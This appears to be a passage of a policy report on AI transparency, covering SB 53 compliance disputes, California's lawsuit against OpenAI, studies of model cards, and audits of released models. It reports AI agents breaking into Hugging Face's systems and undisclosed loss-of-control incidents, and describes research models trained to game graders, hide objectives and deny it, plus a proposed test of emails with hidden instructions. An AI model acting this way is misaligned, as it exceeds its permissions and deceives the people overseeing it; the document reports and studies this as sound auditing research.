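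A federal health rule came closer to requiring a model card. Since January 2025, makers of certified electronic health records have had to supply 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they include, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. These include the tool's intended use, its training data and measures of how valid and fair its predictions are. The makers must give this information to the hospitals and clinicians who use the software, but need not publish it.

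The rule had an advantage over most disclosure laws because it gave specific information to identifiable readers where they work. But in December 2025, less than a year after the duty began, the health department proposed removing it as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. That left very little time to find out whether doctors used the information or made better decisions with it. Making disclosure compulsory also doesn't ensure that it lasts, because governments can lose interest in it as companies can.

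The audits find the largest gaps in what developers disclose about training data, and California and the EU have both made some of this disclosure compulsory. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may still be better off not disclosing. A company that reveals its sources might give a copyright owner the evidence for a large lawsuit. California's training-data law, AB 2013, has no clear path to enforcement, and the general state law that might apply has penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer could rationally accept the small risk of that penalty rather than risk a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The EU's fines are far larger, so the calculation is different there.

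### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 lets developers use a system card as their transparency report. The largest developers had already been publishing system cards for years, so the existence of a card in 2026 is not evidence that the law worked.

It is also hard to say how many developers have complied, because SB 53 creates no public register of transparency reports or of the redactions in them. Developers post the documents on their own websites, so anyone checking compliance has to collect and compare them. The most visible attempt to do this has come from the Midas Project, a small non-profit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises.

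Its first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, a rating that called for extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour under its own framework. The group points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) that OpenAI announced the safeguards in the introduction to its safety report but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside experts, including Mowshowitz, thought the wording was clear.

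The second dispute is simpler to check. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the new legal requirements. The framework has four categories of risk, including loss of control over a model. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each category. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the three system cards gives a tier for any category.

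OpenAI says it is confident that it has complied. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It describes the newer framework as an explanation of how its existing practices fit the regulations. That answer is reasonable for cyber risk, where readers can at least see an equivalent rating. It does not address loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. OpenAI might have carried out the missing assessments privately, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of the results. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI complied.

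Anthropic already had a detailed voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a second document to satisfy the law. Gallagher, a critic of the companies, argues that the second document is much thinner because it defines levels of risk but does not commit Anthropic to any particular response. If she is right, Anthropic could comply fully with the legal document while departing from the more informative voluntary policy.

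The law gives every large developer a reason to make fewer specific promises in its framework, because the attorney general could later accuse it of breaking any promise it makes. A developer also gains no legal right by writing a more precise framework. Patent law differs in at least one respect, since an inventor who explains more can defend broader claims. Amgen lost broad claims because it had explained too little.

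### Evidence for someone to verify

Ziosi describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence that government bodies can check. This approach is called "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study that preceded the law. According to AEI, mandated transparency also holds developers to their safety commitments. The law's defenders do not claim that its documents will teach the public how AI models work.

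The dispute over the missing tiers supports this defence. Because OpenAI had to publish a framework, the Midas Project, a small non-profit, could compare it with the system cards and find the gap within days of Astra's release. Without the framework, there would have been no specific promise to check. The group did not need to understand how Astra works or see anything that wasn't published online.

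Verification has made less progress than disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's analysis similarly argues that the law obtains "disclosure of intentions" when catastrophic risks call for verified compliance. Ziosi partly agrees, saying that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

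The independent audits that Illinois will require would help, but an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can only be as demanding as that framework. Gallagher proposes having someone other than the companies write the standards, as an independent board does for American accountants. The policy analyst Dean Ball objects that AI is changing too quickly for this, an objection AEI also makes to detailed rules. An independent technical body might answer that objection better than a legislature could, because it could revise its standards more often.

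### California's case against OpenAI

The California attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including the new ones on AI. It opened a formal investigation of OpenAI later that year, after AI agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. When the office announced a subpoena to OpenAI, it said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

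California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance. Both kinds of claim are much older than SB 53. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, any profits from the alleged violations, and orders to stop the practices.

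SB 53 seems to have added little to what the public knew about the July attack. As Pho reported, the law did not cover the attack, and OpenAI disclosed it without that law requiring it to. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now wants the state to strengthen the law.

The complaint also contains an unusual comparison between what a developer published and what it knew. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, an outsider who had read all of OpenAI's public disclosures would have known about no more than a third of the incidents, and an auditor checking those documents against a list could not have discovered the rest. The totals do not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

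## Whether information about a model helps people predict it

An auditor can confirm that a document covers the right topics without finding out whether anyone can use it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) draws on an older distinction between nominal transparency, in which an organisation releases information, and effective transparency, in which its audience can understand and use it. Researchers have to give a disclosure to people and test what they can do afterwards to tell which kind it achieves. Some have done this with information about AI models, though mostly with models far simpler than Fable.

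### Interviews about model cards

For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language processing, ethics and related fields, then 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work without formal training in them. The experts looked at a card, in the format Mitchell and colleagues had proposed, for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. Although few language models do anything simpler, all ten experts said the amount of text made the card hard to skim and doubted that a non-expert would understand it or know how to act on it. One reported that even students of the subject needed a cheat sheet for the terminology. Another objected to the card's description of the training data as "fairly neutral" and asked what that meant.

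The researchers then built an interactive card. Readers could type in their own sentences, see how the model labelled them, and check its accuracy on sentences about particular groups of people. Of the 20 analysts, 18 found this version easier to read and understand, and 15 said adding their own examples helped.

Interviews like these are a good way to find out what confuses readers, but Crisan and colleagues did not test whether either card helped anyone predict the model's labels. Some of the interactive card's appeal came from access to the model itself, which any Fable user already has.

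Shorter documents do not satisfy every reader. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes a study of brief cards, each covering the risks and benefits of an AI system such as a licence-plate detector. Some participants found the cards too simplistic, and one compliance expert wanted a full explanation of the material.

### Showing people the whole formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, that used a model small enough to show in full. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the model's help. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the formula, including how many dollars the model added for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions.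 Everyone who had the model's help saw the same predictions, so any difference between those groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

After practising on ten apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the real price. This let the researchers measure three abilities separately.

Showing people the model's formula helped them predict its output only when the formula was short. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, but they found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with lower prices.

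Seeing the short formula did not help people follow the model when they should have. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, who would have done better on average by copying its predictions. But participants who saw the short formula stayed no closer to those predictions than participants who had the eight-feature model without its formula.

Seeing how the model calculated prices also made people worse at noticing a large mistake. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than people who could not. Information overload seems to have been the cause, because the difference almost disappeared in a later experiment when the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual.

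A disclosure can therefore improve people's predictions of a model without improving their decisions. The result with the eight-feature formula is discouraging for system cards, since eight numbers were already too many. The finding about unusual apartments is more useful because it suggests that a prominent warning about when a model goes wrong could help more than extra detail about how it works.

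Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, also found little benefit. They asked 280 people to forecast hourly bicycle rentals and showed about half of them charts of how a model used the weather, the time and the type of day. People who saw the charts were off by 109 bicycles on average, compared with 116 for the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among those who had to choose whether to rely on the model, 64 percent of people with charts relied on it, compared with 60 percent of people without them. Letting people adjust the model's forecast by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who relied on it from 51 to 74 percent.

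This experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect as small as the one they saw. They also scored participants on predicting rentals rather than predicting the model, so their result is evidence about decisions.

### Reading too much into a clear explanation

Nobody can show Fable's formula on a screen, so a system card has to use test results, examples and general descriptions instead. Readers may draw conclusions from these that the evidence does not support.

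In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested for this with 200 people and four common ways of explaining simple models. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and one that it gave no information about. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned $5,000 more. She may conclude that income matters most in the bank's model, but the explanation doesn't compare income with other factors.

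People over-interpreted most the two explanations they understood best: a ranking of the features that mattered to the model and a picture of the boundary between its decisions. People who over-interpreted them were also more confident than people who recognised their limits. A clear chart of refusal rates in a system card could easily have the same effect. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limitations explicitly. In a system card, that would mean listing next to each result the kinds of request that the test left out.

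Asking people for their opinion of a system doesn't test what they know about it. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), people wrote about their experiences while a program rated the emotion in the text. Some versions highlighted how the program had scored each word. The highlighting made some users think the program was more accurate and others think it was less accurate. It reassured people who were puzzled by the rating, but people who already thought they understood the program began to fixate on its flaws. A survey of trust would have recorded these changes in opinion without showing whether anyone could predict the next rating.

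### Generalising from a few answers

Someone who reads test results has to infer how the model will do on other tasks, much as a user does after a few conversations. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected nearly 19,000 examples of such inferences for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and moral reasoning.

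For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. When people did change their estimate, they reasoned as they might about another person, and this could mislead them. For example, people who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that the model would get a basic arithmetic question right. Llama 2, a model from 2023, got the economics question right and the arithmetic question wrong.

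Vafa and colleagues then trained a program to imitate these inferences and simulated people deciding which questions to trust each of eight language models to answer. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest when a wrong answer counted no more heavily than a missed opportunity. It scored lowest when the simulated users had to be 99 percent sure before trusting an answer, because its successes made them overconfident. But the gap was tiny, with GPT-4 at 0.379 and the best model at 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models are also long out of date, so the study is better evidence about how people reason than about which models people misjudge today.

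Other work supports the same conclusion. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they do not. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a finding that people's predictions become less reliable as AI systems become more capable.

Computers are better than people at predicting how a model will perform. *General Scales* also describes earlier research in which a small language model learned to predict a larger one's performance on individual questions without access to the larger model. Test results can evidently contain more predictive information than people find by reading them. If developers published their results for each question, as well as the averages, outside experts could build similar predictors and tell everyone else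 what they found.

### Predicting a chatbot from its instructions

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) came closer to testing a real disclosure. In January 2025, the researchers asked 300 Americans to make decisions involving money, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger or risk on a bet. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, would choose on average when deciding for a human user. They read the exact instructions the chatbot had received and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 percent of the right answer.

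In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own choices, so a generous person tended to expect a generous chatbot. People who had used AI more were no more accurate. When another 300 people predicted other participants' choices, they relied on their own preferences about as much but predicted considerably more accurately.

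Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, but this experiment suggests that reading such instructions is not enough to predict a model well. The experiment can't show whether reading them helps, because every participant who predicted the chatbot's choices saw its instructions. The instructions used in the experiment were also short and general. They told the chatbot to be a "powerful decision-making agent" for a busy user and to answer in the requested format, but didn't indicate how generous or cautious it should be.

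GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may behave more as people expect. He and his colleagues think the tendency to project one's own preferences will last longer, since people with different tastes who all expect the same chatbot to agree with them cannot all be right. The hospital manager, for example, would never obey a stranger's instruction buried in an email, and might assume that Fable wouldn't either. The researchers also show mathematically that people who overestimate how well a chatbot matches them will delegate too much to it. A slightly better chatbot can leave them worse off if they respond to the improvement by handing over decisions that it still makes badly.

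### Complicated systems that people can predict

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They showed 1,250 people a social media feed sorted by one of 25 algorithms, without describing the algorithm. Participants then guessed which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

People predicted an algorithm best when the idea behind it came readily to mind, that idea formed a single concept, and they applied the concept as the algorithm did. When any of these conditions failed, their guesses were little better than chance. Technical complexity was not the obstacle, since people could predict some algorithms that ran on large language models but not some that only counted certain words.

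These participants read no documentation, but the theory suggests when it could have helped them. If an algorithm ranks posts by how often they use words like "I" and "me", few people will notice the rule, but one sentence would explain it. A sentence would help much less with an algorithm that combines many unrelated aims, or one that defines rudeness differently from the reader. That last problem affects system cards too. A reader who learns that Fable refuses harmful requests still has to guess what Anthropic counts as harmful, and a dozen borderline examples would probably help more than a longer definition.

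### The missing experiment

Very few studies measure how well people can predict a model's behavior from a document about it, and it appears that no published experiment has tested whether reading a real system card helps them do so.

| Study | What people had to go on | Were they scored on predicting the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Crisan and colleagues | A standard or interactive model card | No |
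| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | A model's formula, or only its predictions | Yes |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Charts of a model's workings, or none | No, on predicting bicycle rentals |
| Xuan and colleagues | Explanations of simple models | No, on judging statements about the explanations |
| Vafa and colleagues | One earlier answer | Only through a simulation |
| He and colleagues | A chatbot's instructions | Yes, but everyone saw the instructions |
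| Popowski and colleagues | A sorted feed | Yes, but nobody read a description |

Only the apartment experiments compared predictions made with and without a description of the system, and that description was a complete formula.

Two recent studies of chatbots each include part of what is needed to test whether information about a model helps people predict it. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), people read and compared two sets of rules for a chatbot, with items such as "Directly answer the user's specific request", but they could do so without predicting how a chatbot following the rules would behave. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and, before talking to it, predicted on a scale from 0 to 10 how strongly it would show each of eight traits. Asking for such predictions is the right kind of test, but the participants were predicting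 the effect of their own instructions, while a system card's readers have to rely on what a company wrote.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could recruit people who make decisions like the hospital manager's and randomly divide them into four groups. One would read the system card, another a two-page summary of it, and a third an unrelated document. The fourth would spend the same time trying out the model, since the manager could do that instead of reading. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the model would obey the hidden instructions in each of the same 50 emails. Someone other than the developer should write the emails after the card comes out, so that nobody could prepare the model or the card for them.

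Researchers could score the estimates with the Brier score, which weather forecasters use. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the model obeyed, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the emails. A lower score is better. Suppose a fifth of the emails disguise the instruction as a calendar invitation, and the model obeys half the time in those emails and never in the others. It then obeys 10 percent of the time overall.

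| What the reader believes | Expected score |
|---|---|
| No idea, so 50 percent for every email | 0.25 |
| The model never obeys | 0.10 |
| 10 percent for every email | 0.09 |
| 50 percent for the disguised instructions, 0 for the rest | 0.05 |

A card that gave only the average would hardly improve on blind trust. To do much better, readers would have to know which emails are dangerous, and the manager needs the same information to filter them out. The researchers should also ask participants whether they would let the model handle a real inbox, because in the apartment experiments better predictions did not lead to better decisions.

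If the effect were as small as the one in the bicycle study, the experiment would need well over a thousand people. That is affordable, since paying 1,300 people for an hour each would cost roughly $25,000 at the rate He and colleagues paid, about $19 an hour.

Ouellette proposed the closest parallel, a test in which programmers would work from fictitious software patents with different amounts of detail. She suggested in her IPWatchdog article that it could run in an undergraduate computing class or as a programming contest. Like the test with emails, hers scores what readers can do, although it measures how well they rebuild software rather than how well they predict a model.

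Because the patents were invented, the programmers could not have seen the inventions before, whereas many people who read a card for Fable will have used some version of Claude. AI researchers could avoid this problem by training a small model to have a few odd habits, writing several accurate cards for it in different amounts of detail, and testing which details improve readers' forecasts. They would still need to test real cards, because a company's card covers far more behaviour and the people who write it do not know all of the model's habits.

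Ouellette asked whether better disclosure was worth the burden on inventors and the patent office, and the same question applies to system cards. If people predict a model's behavior as well from two pages as from 300, a regulator such as New York's new office could ask for the short version and leave the rest to specialists.

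## What released code and weights let outsiders find out

Specialists can usually learn more from a model than from a document about it, if the developer releases the model. Many developers now release something, and people tend to call all of these releases "open source", though a release can include any of running code, training code, weights and training data. The running code uses the weights to calculate an output from an input. The training code adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and the training data is the text, images or other examples that the model learns from.

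| Release | Rebuilding | Predicting | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Only together with the weights | Good for rules that a programmer wrote, poor for anything the model learned | Shows the order of the steps |
| Training code | A similar model, given the data and enough computing power | Poor | Shows what kind of behaviour the developer rewarded |
| Weights | An exact copy, given the running code | Good, because anyone can run unlimited tests | Lets researchers inspect and alter the model's internal workings |
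| Training data | A similar model, given the training code | Shows which test questions the model has already seen | Lets researchers retrain without some of the data and see what changes |

### Why the code of a neural network says so little

In an ordinary program, the rules are in the code. If a payroll program pays overtime after 40 hours, a programmer wrote that rule and another can find it. The code that runs a language model specifies a long series of multiplications and additions whose outcome depends on the weights. It contains no rule about which requests to refuse. Two models can share every line of this code and respond to the same request in opposite ways because their developers trained them differently.

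People who have a model's weights can run it on any input as often as they like without asking the developer, though nobody can read its behaviour from the weights themselves. They can also record the model's internal activity, alter part of it and see whether the answer changes, which is a step towards explaining the answer.

Outsiders can learn little from a model's weights about where a behaviour came from. When xAI released Grok-1 in March 2024, it published the weights and running code under a permissive licence. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* that xAI had disclosed almost nothing about the training data beyond "a large amount of text data". Researchers with enough hardware could test Grok-1 at length without finding out what data it was trained on.

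### Twitter's recommendation code

In March 2023 Twitter, now called X, published much of the code that chooses which posts its users see. Its owner, Elon Musk, said that anyone interested would be able to predict "with reasonable accuracy" what the site would probably show. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, thought the code helped show which factors Twitter considered. But Twitter had left out key parameters and the trained models, and it was restricting access to the data outsiders needed to check the system's effects.

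The missing parameters matter because they can change the order in which the same code ranks posts. A neural network estimates how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a number that reflects how much Twitter values that action, then adds up the results. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking post A and a 1 percent chance of replying to it, while for post B the chances are 2 percent and 3 percent. If likes and replies count equally, A scores higher, at 0.11 to 0.05. A document accompanying the 2023 release gave a reply 27 times the value of a like, and on that scale B scores higher, at 0.83 to 0.37.

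X published a major update to its public code in September 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined this version, which has about 615,000 lines. They worked backwards from the finished timeline through the code that produced it and found 13 points where the code relied on something X had not published. These included the neural network that ranks posts and the instructions X gives its Grok model for labelling posts as spam or low quality. The published code also sets all 30 values for likes, replies and other actions to zero, which would give every post a score of zero. X supplies the real values when the system runs.

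Even so, the audit turned up facts that outsiders would have struggled to establish by watching their feeds. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for other users. By 2025 those boosts had been removed or were inactive, but the ranking network still received each author's checkmark status, with an unknown effect. The code also lets Grok label posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicted this. However, the system can log how many posts with each label a user sees.

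With the 2023 release, a reader could explain that a subscriber's post ranked above another because of the multiplier. The 2025 release also supports a few firm predictions, such as that a post older than 48 hours won't be ranked, because a hard-coded rule drops it first. These explanations and predictions all rely on rules that a programmer wrote. Readers know what inputs the ranking network receives, but not how it has learned to use them.

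Published code can also mislead. X's repository still contained old code that the current system didn't use, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who didn't realize this code was unused could have accused X of something it had stopped doing. Bekavac and Mayer also couldn't confirm that X was running the code it had published. Musk had said in 2023 that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but by September 2025 the public copy had received only two substantive updates.

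PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code that recommends posts and advertisements on X, and to do so again every four weeks. X then released a rewritten system in which a model similar to Grok does more of the ranking. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), Ruggero Lazzaroni said that researchers like him had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. Citing security, X had also withheld the relative values of likes and replies, which it had disclosed in 2023. A release in May included only a small demonstration model, according to an anonymous web page, *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026).

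John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that X was shifting decisions to neural networks that even its own engineers could not fully understand. If he is right, a company can keep publishing the same kind of code while outsiders learn less from each release.

### DeepSeek-R1 and fully open models

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1, with a paper describing how it had trained the model. In outline, R1 attempted problems whose answers a computer could check, and the training rewarded it for getting them right. Anyone with suitable hardware could run R1, test it and build on it. But DeepSeek did not release its training data or training code.

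Hugging Face's *Open-R1* describes a three-step project to fill those gaps. First, the team would have R1 write out solutions to many problems and train smaller models on those solutions, as DeepSeek had done. Next, it would repeat the reward-based training behind R1-Zero, an earlier version of the model, which meant assembling large new sets of problems in mathematics, reasoning and programming. Finally, it would take a basic language model through the whole sequence of training stages. The project's code repository, Hugging Face's *Open R1*, carries a notice that the work is still in progress.

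The first step was easier than the second because the team could use R1 itself as a teacher, whereas the second required replacing data the team had never seen. If the replacement works, it will show that DeepSeek's recipe is sound, but not what was in DeepSeek's data. For example, if R1 avoids a political subject, researchers can use the weights to document exactly when it does so, but they cannot check which training examples led to this behavior.

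The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, makes its OLMo models fully open by publishing the training data and training code as well as the weights. Researchers can search the data for a test's questions and measure the overlap, which no company in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed. They can also remove a set of documents, train the model again and see whether a behaviour disappears. Training a large model twice is expensive, so they would probably try this on a small one. The published data helps less with predicting what a model will do. For example, the simplest way to find out how OLMo would respond to an unusual email is still to give it the email.

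### Rebuilding from a written description

Machine-learning researchers have tested their own papers by trying to reproduce the results, whereas courts decide by argument whether a patent is enabling. In 2019 Edward Raff reported on a long effort to reproduce the results of 255 papers without using their authors' code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that he succeeded with 162, or 64 percent. That figure can't be compared directly with the 38 percent of nanotechnology patent readers who thought the patents they had read were reproducible, because those readers gave an opinion, while Raff tried to reproduce the results.

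*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could rebuild the experiments in 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch, without looking at the original code. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, divided the papers into 8,316 separate requirements with help from the papers' authors. They ran each agent's program on a fresh computer and graded what it produced. The best agent met 21 percent of the requirements, weighted by importance. On three of the papers, people with machine-learning PhDs and PhD students in the field scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours' work, counting only the best of three attempts at each paper.

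Agents have improved a lot since then. In a cheaper version of PaperBench, the grader reads the agent's code without checking that it reproduces the results. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4 percent on this version in 2025. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model-building team, reported 93.0 percent for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Claude Fable 5. The grader and some of the settings had changed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points. According to The Decoder's article on the model's launch (2026), Qwen3.8-Max was also given a paper on selecting training data, with no starter code. It reproduced all six of the paper's main results and then improved on the paper's method, in about 125 hours.

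However, these scores overstate how informative the papers are. The papers alone left too much unclear, so Starace and colleagues gave every agent a list of clarifications from the original authors, which readers of patents and system cards don't get.

Agents score much lower outside machine learning. UniPat AI's *PaperBenchX* (2026) covers 93 published results in fields such as antenna design, optics and chemistry, and requires agents to use each field's own simulation software. The best agent fully reproduced 13 of them (14 percent), although its average score for partial progress was 59 percent. Papers in these fields leave many choices to the reader, such as how finely to divide the space around an antenna when simulating it. If an agent chooses wrongly, the simulation can run without errors and produce believable numbers for a different device.

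*RECLAIM* provides the most direct evidence of what released materials add to a written description. Salunkhe and colleagues sorted 100 papers from a major 2025 machine-learning conference by what their authors had released. Four agents tried to reproduce one central result from each paper.

| What the paper's authors had released | Results reproduced by the best agent in the group |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
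| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 27% |
| No code, so the agent had to write it | 15% |

Each group has only 33 or 34 papers, so the difference between the first two could easily be chance. The papers published without code may also have been harder to reproduce for other reasons. But the overall pattern is what one would expect if releases help, and all four agents did worst on the papers without code.

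More surprisingly, the best agent failed on most of the papers whose authors had released everything. None of the four agents used the strongest models available in 2026, and they often gave up early, using on average only 29 percent of their computing budget in failed attempts. By contrast, the leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard* lists its benchmark as solved, although that task also involves rerunning a paper's released code. The results probably differ because CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code someone had already managed to run, whereas *RECLAIM* doesn't select papers this way.

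How authors organise a release also matters. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested agents on 150 reproduction tasks from 15 papers. With the ordinary paper and code repository, agents succeeded at 57.4 percent of the tasks. With the same research reorganised into files designed for agents, they did better on eight papers, about the same on five and worse on two.

As readers become more capable, they can rebuild more from the same document because they can fill in missing steps themselves. A description that would have failed an enablement test in 2019 might pass one now. But no reader can work out which documents DeepSeek trained on.

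### Searching for a hidden objective

Outsiders can also use a release for the harder task of looking for behaviour that the developer has not disclosed. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted automated graders would reward, even when users would not want it, and not to admit to doing so. For example, the model had learned that graders gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. They then asked four teams of researchers to find the hidden behaviour.

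Three of the four teams found the objective, and all three had the weights and the training data. They searched the data for suspicious material, questioned the model in unusual ways and used tools that pick out recognisable concepts in its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

This is the best evidence so far that a release can reveal what conversation alone does not. The three successful teams could explain why the model put chocolate in the recipes, not just predict its behavior. But only four teams took part, and the experiment cannot show how much of the success depended on the weights and how much on the data. A developer that released only weights, as DeepSeek did, might leave outsiders much worse off than those three teams.

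Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this kind of experiment repeatable in *AuditBench* by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The investigator, a small Claude model from 2025, questioned each version and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

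With ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts. The most useful additional tool raised this to 58 percent. It had another model write varied opening passages, which the target then continued as plain text rather than as a chat. Another effective tool made the target write the user's side of the conversation. For example, one model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in conversation. With this tool, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator inferred the favoritism from those messages.

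Tools for inspecting or altering the model's internal activity helped less. On the versions easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent. On the versions trained most thoroughly not to confess, the investigator did slightly worse with them than without. The investigator often had the right evidence but misread it. For instance, an inspection tool picked up signs of programming-contest formats in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

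Outsiders may still need the weights despite these results, because the most effective tools depend on controlling the exact text that enters the model, including the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. People who have the weights can always control this text, but companies that sell access to a chatbot generally restrict it. A more capable investigator might also make better use of the inspection tools.

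Both experiments were easier than a real investigation in one respect, because the researchers had planted a single behaviour and the investigators knew there was something to find. Nobody knows how many undisclosed behaviours Fable has, so finding none would be only weak evidence that it has none.

### Whether the law should require release

The most serious objection to a law requiring every developer to publish its models' weights is that people could misuse them. People who have the weights can train away a model's refusals, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Mythos is the same model as Fable with fewer safeguards, so publishing Fable's weights would in effect give Mythos to everyone.

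It might not even give the hospital manager what she needs. Her question is about Fable as Anthropic runs it, with its safeguards, and testing the model without them could give a different answer.

Developers would also lose trade secrets. An AI developer forced to publish its weights would give rivals a finished product and, unlike an inventor who gets a patent, receive nothing in return. For code, Meßmer and Degeling's *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) lists trade secrecy among the reasons audits are difficult, and adds that code alone does not reveal the risks that arise from how people use a platform. Bekavac and Mayer accept that publishing every moderation rule would help spammers and propagandists evade moderation, but point out that outsiders cannot tell which of X's omissions had that justification.

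Cost and skill are weaker objections. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 30 Nvidia H100 chips. Salunkhe and colleagues assume a price of $2 an hour per chip, so the total would be $60 an hour. A university could pay that, though a hospital manager would not pay it to check her inbox. Few people know how to investigate a model, but a few are enough if they publish what they find. AI also makes the work easier. Bekavac and Mayer, a team of two, used Claude to help trace references through X's code and then checked the results themselves.

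These replies justify letting skilled outsiders study the model, but developers can allow this without publishing the model. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and is separate from the AI Act, lets vetted researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. It neither mentions source code nor excludes it from these requests.

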